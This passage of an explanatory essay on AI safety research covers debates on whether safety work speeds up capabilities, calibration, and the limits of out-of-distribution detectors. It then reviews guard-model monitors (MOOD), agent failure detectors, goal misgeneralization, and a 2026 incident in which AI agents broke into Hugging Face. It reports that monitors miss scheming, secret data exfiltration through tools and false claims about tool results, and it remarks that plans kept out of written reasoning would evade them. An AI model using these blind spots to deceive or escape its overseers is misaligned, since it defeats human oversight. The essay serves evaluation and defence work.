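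Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Critch's overview, disagreed with how Critch ranked the risks. As Shah understood him, Critch thought that existing incentives would mostly take care of robustness and of teaching AI systems people's preferences, and that governance would be much harder. Shah had put the chance of an existentially bad failure caused by AI systems not trying to do what people want at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra. His estimate was that low largely because of existing incentives. The two may have agreed about incentives, but Shah was much more optimistic that governance would turn out well by default. His optimism removes some of the reason for preferring governance work, though it doesn't make robustness research any more useful.

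### Christiano and Hendrycks

Hendrycks defended his rule against a similar objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They argued in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, a January 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong. In the interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called capabilities and alignment research "almost the same thing".

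Christiano disagreed with Altman that progress on capabilities makes AI safer, at least where the danger is a system that tries to cause harm. The risk then depends on how safe a system is by the time it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help. But he also thought it would be a mistake to avoid safety work that makes AI more useful, because that would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption.

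Hendrycks replied that plenty of safety research, such as anomaly detection, does not raise general capabilities. He thought researchers should try to advance capabilities as little as possible, even though the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, because uncertainty, competition and motivated reasoning make capabilities work too easy to justify. He cited InstructGPT, an OpenAI alignment team's project to train a model with human feedback. He believed it made ChatGPT arrive much earlier and so drew billions of dollars into AI.

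Christiano argued that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any robustness research that works in practice will make products more valuable. He counted this as an externality, but not as a reason to avoid the work. He said the same of honesty research and, to a lesser degree, interpretability, but did not discuss anomaly detection. Hendrycks said he did not equate commercial value with general capabilities. He accepted that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, and that this could bring dangerous AI slightly closer, but he thought the effect was very small compared with working on capabilities directly. He argued that if even small effects ruled out research, people could not discuss existential risk either, since that also draws attention and investment to AI.

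Much of this is a disagreement about what to call an externality, but Christiano also questioned the trade-off behind the rule. He suggested judging research by something like this formula:

$$\text{Value} = S - X \times C$$

X is how much safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of capabilities, meaning the amount by which the work speeds up AI. Christiano compared a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities to one with 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. The first is worth 10 − X and the second 1, so the first is better if X is less than 9. Ranking projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities would favour the second however large the first one's safety benefit became, because the second project's ratio has a denominator of zero. A strict rule against speeding up AI could therefore prevent a good deal of safety progress. The rule makes more sense if researchers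 are so bad at estimating X, or so biased, that they would do worse by weighing each case.

Christiano also roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even an extra 10% working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, partly because progress also depends heavily on computing power. If dangerous AI were ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring it about five weeks closer.

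An average like this could hide a single project with a large effect, and Hendrycks thought InstructGPT was one. Christiano attributed the excitement over ChatGPT mainly to OpenAI's decision to let anyone use it for free. In his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that RLHF mattered little to the profitability of AI at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Neither gave an example of anomaly detection having a similar effect, and it is difficult to see how methods that leave the model unchanged could have one.

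### The price of confident mistakes

The commercial objection is more serious for calibration. Christiano remarked in the same exchange that AI systems' tendency to state falsehoods confidently was a major obstacle to selling them, and developers now study the problem directly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, is mostly by OpenAI researchers. It argues that models make things up partly because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score on them.

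The paper proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), while one with an 80% chance loses one point (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and should abstain.

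This works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model with GPT-5.6-sol's record in the audit described earlier, about 98% confidence and 82% accuracy, would answer nearly every question under the 90% rule and lose an average of 0.8 points per answer. A business that let such a model answer customers unsupervised whenever it was confident would have the same problem. Better calibration would be worth money to that business even if the model learned no new facts.

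Companies have a reason to work on calibration, but that incentive has not been enough to solve the problem. Developers also want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. That training made the models more useful as products, but their calibration got worse.

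## Do the detectors catch the failures that safety researchers fear?

For years, researchers mostly tested detectors on odd images, not on dangerous behaviour. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard methods are unsound even for images. Their criticism covers any detector built on a classifier trained only on the familiar classes, including the 2016 baseline.

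### A dog among cars and trucks

Suppose someone shows a picture of a dog to a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks. The classifier relies on whatever features separate the two vehicles, so if the dog happens to match the ones that indicate a truck, the classifier labels it "truck" with high confidence. A detector based on maximum softmax probability then does not flag the picture, because that probability measures doubt between "car" and "truck", not whether the picture shows a vehicle.

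Detectors also commonly make the opposite error and flag familiar images as unknown. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used detectors based on this uncertainty to separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Other detectors use the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

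$$d(x)^2 = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

h is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, separately and together. If one feature usually varies by about 1 and another, unrelated one by about 10, a departure of 3 from the class average is a distance of 3 on the first feature and 0.3 on the second.

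A detector that relies on a classifier's features can fail if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish a new kind of object from the ones it was trained on. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified the original three categories with 95% accuracy, but the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', since nothing in training had required it to distinguish them. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

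They chose a hard case, but their broader tests were not reassuring either. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Larger models improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult pair of datasets. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it somewhat. Existing detectors did worse. Limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful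 features raised its AUROC by over ten points on average, but those features differed for each unfamiliar dataset.

Other repairs had their own problems:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about what the model should have learned. This uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, but unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer.
- An extra "none of these" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. When the examples were cups and skyscrapers, the model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed on hamsters.
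- Outlier exposure, the method Hendrycks helped to develop, improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, so it traded robustness for detection.

Some detectors estimate how likely each input is under the training distribution, but a more accurate estimate can make a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the familiar numbers far below 0 rates larger numbers as stranger, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

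Li and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that these detectors have blind spots that are hard to locate beforehand, but not their broader conclusion that the whole approach is flawed. A company could still benefit from a detector that catches most strange inputs, though the rare failure that leads to a catastrophe could be in a blind spot.

### Language models that misbehave in new ways

The most direct test so far is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). It concerns guard models, classifiers that read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Existing guard models have trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one they haven't seen, and developers would soon train on any that researchers found.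 Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out seven known kinds of failure.

They then tried four ways of spotting unfamiliar conversations. The first took the highest score from five separately trained guard models, in the hope that they would disagree about anything new, but the five made nearly identical mistakes and did slightly worse than a single model. The other three used perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), Mahalanobis distance computed on the guard model's internal activations, and a language model's own rating of how certain it was about its safety judgement. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance helped most, and adding both to the guard model's score gave the best average performance.

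The results below are for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model. The threshold is set so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The percentages are recall, the share of bad conversations that the monitor flags.

| Held-out failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
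| Pretending that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Secretly using a tool, for example to send out a user's data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Steering users into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45% or 46%, depending on the combination. Those averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the guard model already caught. Over the seven new failures alone, average recall rose from 31% to 39%, according to the table.

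The detectors helped a good deal with jailbreaks but hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools, which are closer to what people fear from AI agents. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence at the end of an otherwise normal exchange barely changes it. The best monitor missed nearly half of the scheming conversations, even though the assistant in them writes out its hidden plan. A system that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would presumably be harder to catch.

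Adding detectors to a small guard model worked about as well as making the guard model 20 times larger. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors averaged 36.7%, against 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The smaller model with detectors was much better at catching scheming (43% against 25%) but worse at catching cases of steering users into harm (74% against 86%).

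More varied training data is a serious alternative to OOD detectors. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guard models on six of the failures and tested them on the seventh, average recall was about 52% without a detector. Recall on secret tool use rose from 3% to 41%, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 2%. Some of the improvement came from similarities among the test sets, especially the two about tools. Still, a developer who can collect examples of many failures may gain more from them than from a detector.

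### Mostly false alarms

A recall of 45% may sound useful, but its value depends on how rare the failures are. Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of conversations that are bad. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 45 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 223 would be real. Raising recall from 39% to 45% catches six more bad conversations. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%.

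A monitor like this can still be useful as a first filter, cutting the reviewers' work from a million conversations to about 10,000, which a second, more careful model could check. But it misses over half of the bad conversations. OOD detection also helps less at stricter thresholds. In Feng and colleagues' tests, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combinations with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance beat the guard model alone by only one to two points.

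The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data did not cover. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. If 1% of the million conversations were in Swahili, the number of false alarms would roughly double. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the Swahili rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. The fix is easy once someone notices the problem, but new languages, topics and products keep appearing, and each could cause a similar increase in false alarms.

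The same arithmetic limits monitors for AI agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that sometimes leave a task unfinished without any error message. Their detector compares an agent's internal activations with those from successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.787, better than using the length of the transcript (0.640) or asking another language model whether the run had failed (0.433). On failures without a tool error, its AUROC dropped to 0.624. With a 10% false positive rate, a quarter of the detector's alarms were real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first.

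### An agent with the wrong goal

Those agents failed by giving up. A more worrying failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The agent can then pursue the wrong goal with full competence.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. They let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places, and used 1,000 levels to compare ways of deciding when to ask.

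The agent did better with any help than with none, but detectors based on uncertainty about its next action mostly requested help only after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. Requesting help at random moments worked better than these detectors and about as well as Deep SVDD, an established anomaly detector. The agent's internal state seemed not to represent the coin, so a detector reading that state could not detect that the coin had moved. This is the same problem as with the dogs and cats, since training did not require the agent to track the coin separately from the wall.

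*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Benjamin Plaut, one of the study's authors, describes a follow-up in which the helper takes over for the rest of the level after the first request. It reports that two simple methods did best. One applied maximum softmax probability to the agent's choice of action, and the other asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help.

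The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, which gives it more chances to ask for help. If it asks with a probability of 1% per step, the chance that it has asked is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly seldom asks. Plaut points out that the rule helps only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the delay before the agent asks could be fatal.

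The result is therefore stronger evidence against the sophisticated detectors than for the simple rule. It also comes from a small game, and Plaut knew of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games when he wrote the agenda. He accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. His approach is meant to train agents to be cautious, not to catch ones that are already deceptive.

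### Do the methods carry over, and will smarter models be enough?

Methods from image classification carry over to other settings, including language models, to a limited extent. Mahalanobis distance improved the monitors in MOOD, a similar distance worked on customer service agents, and the 2016 baseline was among the best methods in CoinRun. But good scores on photographs don't predict good scores elsewhere, and people have to refit the detectors for each use. Naagarajan and Streif found that their record of normal behaviour did not work for a different agent, which is a problem because developers replace models every few months.

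The evidence that smarter models will solve the problem is mixed. In MOOD, recall for the Qwen monitors with both detectors rose from 36.7% to 43.5% as the models grew, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 0.5%. The largest Gemma monitor did worse than the medium-sized one, possibly because of poor training settings. These models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the best ones.

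Stronger models have struggled with related tasks too. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models had difficulty telling faulty agent runs from normal ones, while a specially trained detector did better. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), frontier agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when some of it was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's judgement about when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. Greater ability had not produced this skill by itself, but developers can teach it, and newer models may already be better than those tested in April.

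The optimists' best example of anomaly detection catching dangerous behaviour by AI agents outside a laboratory is from July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the combined signals of an anomaly detection system that uses language models to sort through security records. But by then the agents had stolen credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes.
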